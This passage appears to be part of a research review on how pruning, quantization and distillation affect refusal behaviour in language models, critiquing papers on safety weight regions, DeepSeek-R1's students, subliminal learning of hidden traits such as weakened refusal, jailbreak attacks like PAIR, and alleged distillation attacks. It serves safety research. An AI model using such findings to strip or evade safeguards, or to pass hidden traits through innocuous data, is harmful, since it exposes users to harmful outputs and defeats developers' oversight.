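Refusals are rare in the general text that people use for calibration, so they may be at risk if pruning harms rare things first, as it often does in image classifiers. In 2019 Hooker and colleagues found that pruning harmed some classes of image much more than others while overall accuracy changed little. Holste and colleagues later found the same pattern for rare diseases in medical images and called it long-tail forgetting.

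In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026), Khalid, Saleem and colleagues tested whether the choice of pruning rule matters. They used chest X-rays, with 88 to 44,625 training images per label, and photographs of skin lesions, with 203 to 10,944. They pruned classifiers by magnitude, with SNIP, at random, and with GraSP, a rule designed to keep a network trainable. Under all four rules, recognition of rare conditions generally declined at lower sparsity than recognition of common ones, though some individual conditions were exceptions.

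Random pruning produced the same pattern without using any scores, so bad scores can't be the whole explanation. Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network learns many overlapping ways to recognise a common disease and only a few for a rare one, so removing any weights hurts recognition of the rare one more.

Khalid and colleagues used SNIP and GraSP to choose which weights to prune before training the networks on medical images. Those networks never trained on rare conditions with all their weights, so their results don't strictly show forgetting. Only magnitude and random pruning removed weights from trained classifiers.

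Refusal may be less fragile than knowledge of a rare disease because, although refusals are uncommon in web text, developers deliberately train chat models on them at length. A model may have learned many overlapping ways to recognise ordinary harmful requests but few ways to recognise unusual ones.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, report the opposite pattern for features inside language models. They trained one sparse autoencoder on a model's activations and another on those of its pruned copy. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature of the pruned copy were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They then divided the original model's features into five groups by how often each was active.

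| Model and pruning | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rarest fifth surviving (%) | Most frequent fifth surviving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda 30% | 17.7 | 20.9 | 95.7 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda 50% | 17.7 | 53.1 | 91.3 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude 50% | 17.7 | 2,583 | 77.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda 30% | 64.2 | 822 | 85.2 | 35.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda 50% | 64.2 | 34,020 | 65.2 | 0.6 |

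As Borobia and colleagues suggest, this would be good news for label-free pruning if the features behind refusal are rarely active. But they didn't test any safety features, and several of the pruned models were broken. Of those in the table, only Llama 3.2 1B with 30% of its weights removed still predicted text nearly as well as the original model.

The pruning of Gemma 3 1B may also have been faulty. Borobia and colleagues state that Wanda always gave better perplexity than magnitude pruning at the same sparsity, but their own figures show it doing two to three times worse on this model at 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity. At 20%, perplexity was 286 with Wanda and 94 with magnitude pruning.

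A more serious concern is that the survival figures may reflect how the autoencoders were trained. When Borobia and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random starting values, fewer than 4% of the features matched. When they compared autoencoders trained on the original and pruned models, more than half often matched, apparently because both autoencoders started from the same values. A feature that is seldom active gets few updates during training, so it may stay close to its starting direction in both autoencoders and be counted as surviving regardless of how pruning changed the model.

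This would explain why 65% of the rarest features "survived" in a copy of Gemma 3 1B whose perplexity had risen to 34,020. Training two autoencoders from the same starting values on activations from unrelated models of the same size would be a simple check. If rare features still matched, the matches would have nothing to do with pruning.

Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the surviving features mattered more to the model's output. They switched off one feature at a time and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. In Llama 3.2 1B, the average change was 0.497 for the best-preserved features and 0.498 for the worst-preserved, and the results were similarly close in the other models. They conclude that a feature's survival doesn't predict its importance.

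But the figures are suspiciously close. Each test replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which left out about 36% of the variation in Llama's activations. Only 64 of the autoencoder's 16,384 features were active on any one token, so switching off a single feature would usually have changed nothing. Reconstruction error probably caused most of the measured change, and it would be the same whichever feature was switched off. If so, the test can't show whether the surviving features matter more.

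Even if rare features survive, a rare behaviour can disappear, because a feature also has to influence the output. Khalid and colleagues found this in classifiers after magnitude pruning had removed 95% of their weights. In a late layer, at most 28% of the activations were close to zero, so most of the layer was still active. But for at least 99% of the activations, a small change had almost no effect on the score for the condition in the image.

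The same could happen less drastically in a chat model. Suppose a feature for harmful requests adds 3.0 to the score for refusing, and everything else adds 2.5 to the score for complying. If pruning weakens the feature's effect by a fifth, it adds only 2.4, and the model complies. An autoencoder would still find the feature, pointing in the same direction. A behaviour that many features support would be more likely to survive the same loss.

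### Whether different safety data gives the same weights

Safety-aware selection avoids relying on ordinary text, but it only works if the safety data leads to the right weights. One test is whether different sets of harmful requests lead to the same ones. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, took several published methods for finding a "safety region", a set of weights, neurons or layers on which safe behaviour is said to depend. They ran each method on ten datasets and compared the ten regions $S_0, \dots, S_9$ by their overlap:

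$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|S_0 \cap S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_9|}{|S_0 \cup S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_9|}.$$

The overlap is the number of weights that appear in all ten regions divided by the number that appear in at least one. It is 1 if all the regions are identical and 0 if no weight appears in every one. Li, Su and colleagues then removed from each region the weights that also ranked high on ordinary instructions, and recalculated the overlap. The ranges in the table cover different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, region sizes from 1% to 9% of the weights.

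| Method | What it selects | Overlap | Overlap without ordinary weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | weights in small add-on matrices | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Li, Su and colleagues conclude that current methods fail to find a stable safety region. But these overlaps are far above chance. If each region were a random 1% of the weights, the expected overlap would be about

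$$\frac{0.01^{10}}{1 - 0.99^{10}} \approx 10^{-19}.$$

Even for random regions of 9%, it would be below one in ten billion.

Requiring a weight to appear in all ten regions is also a strict test. Suppose each region has 100 weights, of which 80 appear in every region and 20 appear in no other. The overlap is

$$\frac{80}{80 + 10 \times 20} = 0.29,$$

which is about the lowest value for SNIP, although any two of these regions agree on four-fifths of their weights. Other arrangements can also give 0.29, but with ten regions of equal size, two of them must share about two-thirds of their weights on average, if not more. Li, Su and colleagues show that the regions vary with the data, but not that the methods find something different each time.

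The drop in overlap after removing the ordinary weights is more informative. In the same example, suppose 40 of the 80 shared weights also matter for ordinary instructions. Removing them leaves an overlap of 40/240, or 0.17, which is within the range for SNIP. Much of the stable part of a safety region seems to consist of weights that the model uses for everything, as Wei and colleagues also found. A label-free score would tend to keep those anyway. A safety-aware method needs to also keep the weights that matter mainly to safety, and these vary most from dataset to dataset.

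The overlap also depends on where the requests come from. Nine of the ten datasets were samples from one collection, and the tenth, from a different source, was the data each method had originally used. With SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, adding the ninth sample lowered the overlap by 3.3%, while adding the tenth dataset lowered it by 23.7%.

Li, Su and colleagues also built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as cybercrime or drugs. With SNIP and Wanda, the regions found from two datasets overlapped more when their requests were closer in meaning, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.77. These correlations rest on only ten pairs of datasets, and not all are statistically significant. With SafeNeuron the correlation was weak, at 0.12 to 0.28. Still, a developer who scores weights using one narrow set of harmful requests may fail to protect some of the weights needed for other kinds.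 Several of the protection methods used examples from AdvBench alone.

Li, Su and colleagues didn't measure the overlap among ten regions computed from ten sets of ordinary instructions, so their experiment doesn't show whether safety regions vary more than regions for other abilities, such as arithmetic or translation. They also didn't test what the regions do. Two methods could protect different weights and preserve refusals equally well, because a model may have several ways of producing the same refusal.

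Experiments suggest that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without changing the weights that score highest for safety. Wei and colleagues froze those weights while they fine-tuned a chat model on ordinary instructions. Even with 67% of all its weights frozen, the model ended up complying with 89% of harmful requests, compared with 94% when none were frozen. Li, Su and colleagues note that two other studies found that freezing does help, so the question is unsettled.

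The SafeLayer method looks for a run of whole safety layers instead of single weights. In every dataset that Li, Su and colleagues tried, the model's activations for harmful and harmless requests began to separate at about the same layers. But they couldn't reproduce the method's second step, which is supposed to find exactly where the safety layers end, and its results changed with the data. It may be easier to find roughly where a model detects harm than to identify exactly which weights make it refuse.

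### "Safety experts"

In mixture-of-experts models, some researchers look for whole experts that safety depends on. They compare how often the router chooses each expert for harmful and harmless requests, and call an expert a "safety expert" if the router chooses it much more often for one type of request than the other. If the label is right, a developer pruning such a model could protect refusals by keeping those few experts.

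*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) tested whether these experts influence refusal more than randomly chosen ones. They did in GPT-OSS-20B but not in Mixtral 8x7B or OLMoE. The random comparison is essential because Elluru and colleagues' "critical" components also looked important until pruning random ones affected refusals just as much.

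Even in GPT-OSS-20B, the apparent concentration in a few experts largely disappeared when Marbut and colleagues counted all four experts whose outputs the model combines for each token. The concentration appeared when they counted only the top-ranked expert, which has only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth.

The predictions were poor, possibly because some experts help to recognise a harmful request and others help to produce the refusal. How often the router chooses an expert may mainly identify the first kind, and a developer who kept only those experts could end up with a model that recognises harmful requests and answers them anyway. Similarly, the extra rounding error in Kadadekar's "safety-associated" neurons didn't predict which builds would lose refusals.

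In OLMoE, refusal may depend little on particular experts. The experts that Marbut and colleagues picked by routing did no better than random ones. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues could leave out the lowest-ranked experts without a clear rise in compliance, provided they restored the total weight of the rest.

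## What distillation does to safety behaviour

A distilled student can refuse harmful requests less often than its teacher, even though distillation itself deletes no weights. There are three plausible explanations. The training data may contain too few harmful requests for the student to learn how the teacher handles them. Training may overwrite refusals the student already had, since developers often use a finished chat model as the student. Or the student may learn from the teacher's occasional harmful replies and produce such replies more often than the teacher does.

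What an experiment can detect depends on what it compares. A student that refuses less than its own starting model has lost something in training, whereas one that refuses less than its teacher may only have failed to learn. To show that students magnify flaws, researchers have to weaken a teacher by a known amount and check whether its student gets worse by more than that. (The Minitron students in UNICOMP began as pruned copies of their own teacher, so pruning could also explain their loss.)

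### DeepSeek-R1's students

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. It also released six smaller models distilled from R1. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) describe in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* how DeepSeek made two of these by training existing Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 samples of R1's output. R1's own training included a safety stage, in which a model trained on 106,000 labelled prompts scored its replies. DeepSeek documents no such stage for the distilled models.

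Some of R1's protection comes from an external risk-control system, which a student model doesn't get by training on R1's replies. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) rates the model's inherent safety as moderate, about level with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and as much better when the external system runs alongside it.

The students may still have inherited some of R1's habits of refusal. When Yamaguchi and colleagues asked the 8-billion-weight Llama student about identity theft, its response depended on the first sentence of its reasoning. It complied almost every time, with an average score of 0.98 out of 1, if they made it begin by treating the question as its own puzzle, but always refused if it began by noting that someone was asking. The 7-billion-weight Qwen student responded similarly to the same openings, scoring 1.00 and 0.13. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both students learned this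 from R1. But an opening that sets out to solve a problem might lead any reasoning model to solve it, so the test needs repeating on a model with a different teacher.

The largest student allows the clearest comparison because its starting model, Llama 3.3 70B, had already been trained to refuse harmful requests. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared this student with Llama 3.3 70B and R1. The table gives the percentage of each model's responses that were safe.

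| Test | Llama 3.3 (start) | Student | R1 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench, harmful requests | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| MITRE, help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The student did worse than its starting model, Llama 3.3, on all four tests, so training overwrote some of its safeguards. There is little sign that training magnified R1's flaws. The student was about six points less safe than R1 on two tests but 15 points safer on help with cyberattacks. It had not become more willing to answer prompts in general, since it fully answered 94.8% of 250 harmless ones, compared with 96.8% for Llama 3.3.

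Results in Chinese are mixed. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared all six students with the chat models they take to be the starting points. One task used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model recognises risky content, and the other asked risky questions that the model should decline.

| Student | Risks recognised (%) | Questions refused (%) | Harmful replies (%) |
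|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5 → 54.4 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0 → 66.5 | 64.2 → 60.5 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 69.2 → 76.5 | 60.7 → 59.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6 → 81.9 | 63.9 → 59.4 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7 → 82.1 | 63.7 → 62.9 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
| Llama 70B | 87.4 → 82.6 | 52.5 → 55.1 | 6.9 → 3.5 |

Zhang, Lei and colleagues see an overall decline. Recognition did fall in four of the six students, but harmful replies also became rarer in four. The percentages fit a refusal test of 463 questions, so the other two students gave six and four more harmful replies. The most consistent loss was in recognising discrimination, which fell in all six students, by 2 to 25 points.

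Some of these comparisons may use the wrong starting model. Zhang, Lei and colleagues list chat versions, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as the starting models. Yamaguchi and colleagues instead list Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, names that normally refer to versions without chat training. If Yamaguchi and colleagues are right, the students trained from those two models had few trained refusals to lose and must have learned most of their current ones from R1's samples.

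### Distillation on harmless tasks

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) tested for overwriting more directly. The students were small Llama, Gemma and Qwen chat models that already refused most harmful requests, and each had a larger model from its own family as its teacher. They were trained on about 15,000 ordinary instructions with reference answers. The loss gave equal weight to reproducing those answers and matching the teacher's probabilities.

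They trained each student in two ways, with and without the chat template, the markers that show a model where the user's message ends and its own reply begins. The next table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each student and its starting model complied with. Every test in the table used the markers.

| Student and test | Start | Distilled without template | Distilled with template |
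|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

Harmless data can clearly weaken refusals, though by very different amounts. On AdvBench's blunter requests, no student complied with more than 6%.

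Training without a teacher often weakened safety about as much as distillation did. When Budathoki and colleagues trained Gemma on the reference answers with the template but no teacher, its compliance on SORRY-Bench rose to 53.2%, slightly more than with a teacher. Qwen's results were also similar with and without a teacher. Only Llama did much worse with a teacher, complying with 39.8% of HarmBench requests, compared with 22.5% without one.

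In a test by Budathoki and colleagues, Gemma complied with 18.3% of SORRY-Bench requests when only the student used the template, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 51.4% when both did. The large loss of refusals appeared only when the formats matched, which suggests that the student's template doesn't cause most of the damage, contrary to their conclusion. Students with mismatched formats may have kept their refusals because they learned less from their teachers in general.

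Budathoki and colleagues advise distilling without the template and then deploying with it. This works on the tests above, but some of the damage appears when the model is used without the template. When they also left the template's markers out of the test requests, Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 19.9% before distillation to 41.0% after distillation without the template. Qwen's rose from 44.9% to 57.7%. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the markers out.

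The refusal direction changed more here than in any of the quantized builds that Kadadekar examined. After distillation with the template, its cosine similarity with the original direction was 0.53 in Gemma, 0.54 in Qwen and 0.75 in Llama. The distance between the average harmful and average harmless activations, which Kadadekar had suggested measuring, fell by 52%, 30% and 9% respectively. Without the template, the cosine similarities stayed at 0.97 or above and the distance in Llama grew slightly, yet Llama's compliance on HarmBench still rose by 17.6 points. The harmless prompts used to measure these changes came from the collection used for training, so some of the shift may only reflect the students having learned those tasks.

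### Distilling the refusals themselves

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on a teacher's refusals, which should solve the problem if missing examples are its only cause. They gave about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three chat models on its replies. They then tested these students on 3,150 other prompts and compared them with the teacher and with their starting models. The teacher complied with 3.1% of the test prompts.

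| Student | Start (%) | Trained on all replies (%) | Trained on simple refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

All three models complied more often after training on the full set, although Llama's increase was not statistically significant. Gemma's increase was large and appeared again in repeated runs, with an average of 19.7%. Gemma became less safe than both its starting model and its teacher.

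Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that three things combined to cause this. The first is the content of the replies. A language model classed 57% of them as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" cases, such as careful answers about controversial history or cautious handling of an unsafe role-play. The second is that distillation magnified o1-mini's own flaws. The third, which they consider the most important, is general forgetting, since all three students also got worse at school mathematics.

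The last column of the table is evidence against forgetting as the main cause. Students trained only on simple refusals lost about as much mathematical ability as the others, but the Llama and Qwen students were safer than before training. Llama's mathematics score fell from 70.4% to 61.5%, while its compliance with harmful prompts more than halved. So the choice of replies mattered a great deal. A control trained on an equally small random sample of replies would show how much of the improvement came from having less data.

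Distillation may have magnified o1-mini's harmful compliance, but this is unproven. If o1-mini complied as often on the training prompts as on the test prompts, the students would have trained on about 870 harmful replies out of 28,190. Training only on simple refusals removed both the harmful replies and the boundary cases, so it doesn't show which of the two caused the damage.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, filtered the replies of the teacher model, R1, before training on them. They gave R1 harmful questions combined with jailbreak templates and kept 1,000 answers that a safety classifier accepted, along with 100 answers to harmless questions. They further trained R1's students on this data and compared each student before and after. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, the success rate of plain harmful requests fell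 from 60% to 20%. Against PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a jailbreak to make it work, the rate fell only from 66% to 54%.

The reasoning that came with the refusals seems to be the cause. In many accepted answers, the refusal followed reasoning about whether to play along with the jailbreak's framing, for instance by adopting the requested character. Zhang, Loye and colleagues call this "weak vacillation". It isn't harmful by itself, so the classifier accepted it, and its share of the data rose from 33% to 66% as other bad answers were removed. Removing every other risky pattern didn't help, but removing weak vacillation as well cut attack success from 45% to 21%.

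Telling R1 to refuse immediately, without considering alternatives, produced much better training data. The PAIR jailbreak attack succeeded 13% of the time, averaged over four models, when they were trained on these replies, compared with 63% when they were trained on R1's ordinary ones. But over-refusal also rose, from about 2% to 7.5% on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

### Shorter reasoning

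Reasoning models decide whether to refuse partly while they reason, so training them to reason more briefly could weaken their refusals. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several models trained this way with the originals. One method, L1, lowered Qwen3-8B's share of safe replies to 400 harmful requests from 68.8% to 58.8%, but the model improved on a multilingual knowledge test and became better at admitting when it couldn't answer a question.

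Zeng and colleagues class L1 as distillation, but it relies on reinforcement learning (training by reward), so it is better evidence about overwriting than about what a student inherits. Overwriting may also be only part of the explanation. Adding "Be concise" to the system prompt, without any training, lowered the same model's score to 63.0%, more than half of the drop seen with L1. On tasks that required several harmful steps, however, the instruction made the model slightly safer, while L1 made it less safe.

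L1 changed safety by less than two points in two smaller models, including one distilled from R1. Both already answered most of the harmful requests, so their safety scores had less room to fall. Zeng and colleagues also trained models on preferences for replies that were both short and safe. This shortened the reasoning by 19.3%, and Qwen3-8B's safety score fell only to 65.0%. In two other models, the score rose by 4 and 11 points. None of the four benchmarks measures refusals of harmless requests, so some of that gain could be over-refusal.

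### Subliminal learning

A student can also acquire a trait that its training data never mentions. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. They told a teacher that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They kept only the replies that consisted entirely of numbers and separators, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of them. Then they asked the student 50 questions about its favourite animal and collected 100 replies to each.

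When the teacher had a preference for wolves, the share of the student's replies that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% under the student's default system prompt. The effect was fragile, since the same student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its replies when tested without that prompt.

Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The students acquired the trait most strongly when that set was medium-sized, and didn't acquire it when all the weights were trained. They conclude that subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced subliminal learning in a small model while training all its weights, so LoRA can't be necessary.

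*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that subliminal learning is most consistent when the teacher and student derive from the same model. To see why, suppose a toy model continues number sequences according to the sum $w_1 + w_2$, while its preference for wolves depends on $w_2$ alone. Both weights start at 1. Training the teacher to prefer wolves raises its $w_2$ to 1.2, which also raises the sum to 2.2. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to match that sum will raise both weights equally, to 1.1, so it gains half of the teacher's increase in preference for wolves from numbers alone. If the student's preference depended on some third weight, training on the same numbers would leave that preference unchanged.

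The general argument, which Tang and colleagues attribute to Cloud and colleagues, works the same way. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0 + \Delta$ the teacher's weights after a small change. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student reduces the squared difference with a small training step of size $\eta$, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top} J \Delta$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

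$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. This guarantee no longer holds if the student has different starting weights, because its $J$ is then different. Even with the same starting weights, the argument covers only small steps and doesn't establish how much of a particular trait transfers.

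*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that shared starting weights are required. Tang and colleagues show that the effect can occur without them, although it is far weaker. They used Pythia models with 160 million weights that differed in their initial random values, the order of their training text, or both. They counted how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

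| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median rise among those (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same initial values, different text order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different initial values, same text order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 |

On-policy distillation, which uses the student's own text, transferred preferences between models more easily. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is easier to explain than learning from numbers. The text never mentioned bears, but the teacher gave bear-related words higher probabilities, and the student could learn from those directly. When Tang and colleagues excluded 43 animal names from the loss, the effect shrank sharply.

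### How much weakened refusal passes on

A preference for wolves is harmless. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured whether weakened refusal can pass on in the same way. They subtracted varying amounts of the refusal direction from a teacher's activations while it answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts. Students of the same model family then trained on those answers. A control student trained on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts. The transfer ratio is the share of the teacher's loss that the student takes on:

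$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's compliance} - \text{control student's compliance}}{\text{altered teacher's compliance} - \text{original teacher's compliance}} .$$

The table gives compliance with 100 harmful requests, according to GPT-4.1.

| Amount subtracted | Llama-2-7B teacher (%) | Qwen2.5-7B teacher (%) | Llama student (%) | Qwen student (%) | $\tau$, Llama | $\tau$, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
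| None | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14 | 23 | 1 | 12 | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 59 | 5 | 25 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 83 | 25 | 41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 92 | 33 | 60 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Llama's student kept nearly all its refusals until the teacher had lost almost all of its own, while Qwen's student got steadily worse as its teacher did. With 100 requests, the figures are rough (the interval for the 60% figure is about 50% to 69%), but the largest changes are much larger than chance would explain.

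This experiment directly tests whether students magnify their teachers' loss, and it showed no magnification. The students took on at most 61% of the teacher's loss, excluding the smallest alteration, which changed the teachers too little to give a usable ratio. A student could still magnify other flaws, such as a habit of giving harmful replies, if those replies appear in its training data.

Training the control students on harmless answers from an unaltered model of the same family raised their compliance by only one or two points, whereas training Gemma on harmless reference answers in Budathoki and colleagues' experiment raised its compliance by more than 30 points. Training may overwrite less when the answers resemble what the student would have written anyway.

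König and colleagues may not have shown truly subliminal learning. A teacher with its refusal direction weakened might write harmless answers differently, with fewer warnings or a more eager opening, and a student could learn that style from the visible text. They also did not subtract a random direction of the same size as a control, so some of the loss might result from disturbing the teacher in any way. Someone choosing training data would face much the same practical problem, because nothing in the answers would look harmful.

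### What filtering can miss

Developers often filter distillation data for harmful text. The experiments above suggest three ways a filter can fail. It may find nothing to remove, as when a weakened teacher answers harmless prompts. It may keep refusals whose reasoning trains the student to hesitate. In on-policy distillation, a filter that checks the student's text can miss a trait carried by the teacher's probabilities.

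Altering the data might work better in some cases. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the hidden signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, the replacements kept 40–92% of the effect in three Pythia models and 5–36% in larger OLMo models. Shuffling also leaves those frequencies unchanged, so it may not protect every model.

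It is more reliable to test the teacher's refusals before using it, and then to test the student against both its starting model and a control student. A teacher from a different model family may also pass on less, though Tang and colleagues' on-policy results show that this is not guaranteed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that a student in effect learns to add a fixed direction to its activations. If that also holds for refusal, comparing the student's activations before and after distillation might reveal the change, but so far refusal directions have predicted the behaviour of compressed models poorly.

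### A teacher that refuses more

The same mechanism can strengthen refusals. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) make a safety teacher by adding the refusal direction to a model's activations, so that it refuses every request, harmful or not. They compare its next-token probabilities with the original model's and pick the 50 tokens whose probability the direction raises most. With one-token replies, these are mostly openings like "Sorry". With longer replies, they include words that give the reason for refusing, such as "illegal" and "unethical".

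The student starts as an unaltered copy of the same model. It writes its own replies to 100 harmful requests, and training moves its probabilities for the 50 selected tokens, $S$, towards the teacher's:

$$L = \sum_{v \in S} p_{\text{student}}(v) \log \frac{p_{\text{student}}(v)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)} .$$

Because the sum is limited to these tokens, the loss is lowest when the student gives each one $1/e$, or about 37%, of the teacher's probability. Li, An and colleagues don't discuss this effect. If the teacher begins with "Sorry" with probability 0.9, the loss is lowest when the student does so with probability 0.33. Training therefore pushes the student towards a weaker version of the teacher, which is probably useful when the teacher refuses everything. Rescaling the selected probabilities to add up to one made Qwen2.5-7B even safer, but lowered its general ability by three points.

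The next table compares each student with its starting model. Attack success is an average over seven tests, and general ability over five.

| Model | Attack success before (%) | After (%) | General ability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9 | 0.9 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6 | 1.5 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | 4.1 | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8 | 3.5 | 63.6 | 63.2 |

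The method clearly helped the Qwen models and did little for Llama-3-8B. It depends on choosing the right tokens. When Li, An and colleagues chose the 50 tokens from the original Llama-3-8B's replies instead of the safety teacher's, most were formatting tokens such as line breaks, and attack success on one test rose from 1% to 75%.

SafeSteer is a promising remedy for compression but has not been tested as one, because all four students were the same size as their teachers and already refused nearly every harmful request. The method needs a working refusal direction, which pruned and quantized models usually keep, so a developer could try it on a compressed copy that had lost some refusals. The main results again lack a direct test of over-refusal, which matters when the teacher also refuses harmless requests.

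### Claims about unauthorised copies

AI companies have begun to cite lost safeguards as a reason to stop rivals from distilling their models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It says that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards" and are unlikely to retain the original's protections.

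The weaker part of that claim is plausible. According to Anthropic, the three companies mainly sought reasoning, coding and tool use, and such data would contain few refusals. Even a student trained on thousands of refusals can end up less safe than its teacher, as o1-mini's students did. Distillation also does not copy the filters and account checks that a company runs outside its model.

The resulting models may still have safeguards, but Anthropic reports no refusal tests of them. A student's safety also depends on its starting model and on any safety training its developer adds, and DeepSeek gave R1 such training. Distillation can weaken safeguards in the same way whether or not the teacher's owner agreed to it. DeepSeek distilled R1 into its own official students, and the largest lost some of the safeguards of its starting model, Llama 3.3.

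## How to tell whether a compressed copy has changed

People who compress a model usually compare the copy's perplexity and average accuracy with the original's. In both measures, gains on some items can cancel losses on others, so a copy can answer many questions differently from the original and still score almost the same.

### Why averages hold steady

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, used the term "flip" for an answer that changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after compression. They compared chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with copies quantized in six ways, on seven standard tests. Average accuracy changed by at most about two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only 8-bit GPTQ caused almost no flips. When they pruned a model with Wanda or removed whole layers, flips rose steadily with the amount removed,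 while accuracy barely changed.

Models are less confident in their wrong answers, so compression is more likely to change them. On the knowledge test MMLU, the gap in probability between Llama-2-70B's two leading options averaged 0.76 when its answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A 4-bit copy changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. This difference helps explain why compression doesn't spoil far more right answers than it corrects, even though a question with four options has three wrong ones.

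Suppose the original model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and the compressed copy gets 30 of those wrong and changes its answer on 53 of the other 400. If a third of those 53 answers become right, the copy gains about 18. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues note that a changed wrong answer usually has a better than one-in-three chance of becoming right, which brings the gains and losses closer together.

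Perplexity can hide changes in the same way. If $p_n$ is the probability that a model gives to the $n$th token of a test text, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_n\right).$$

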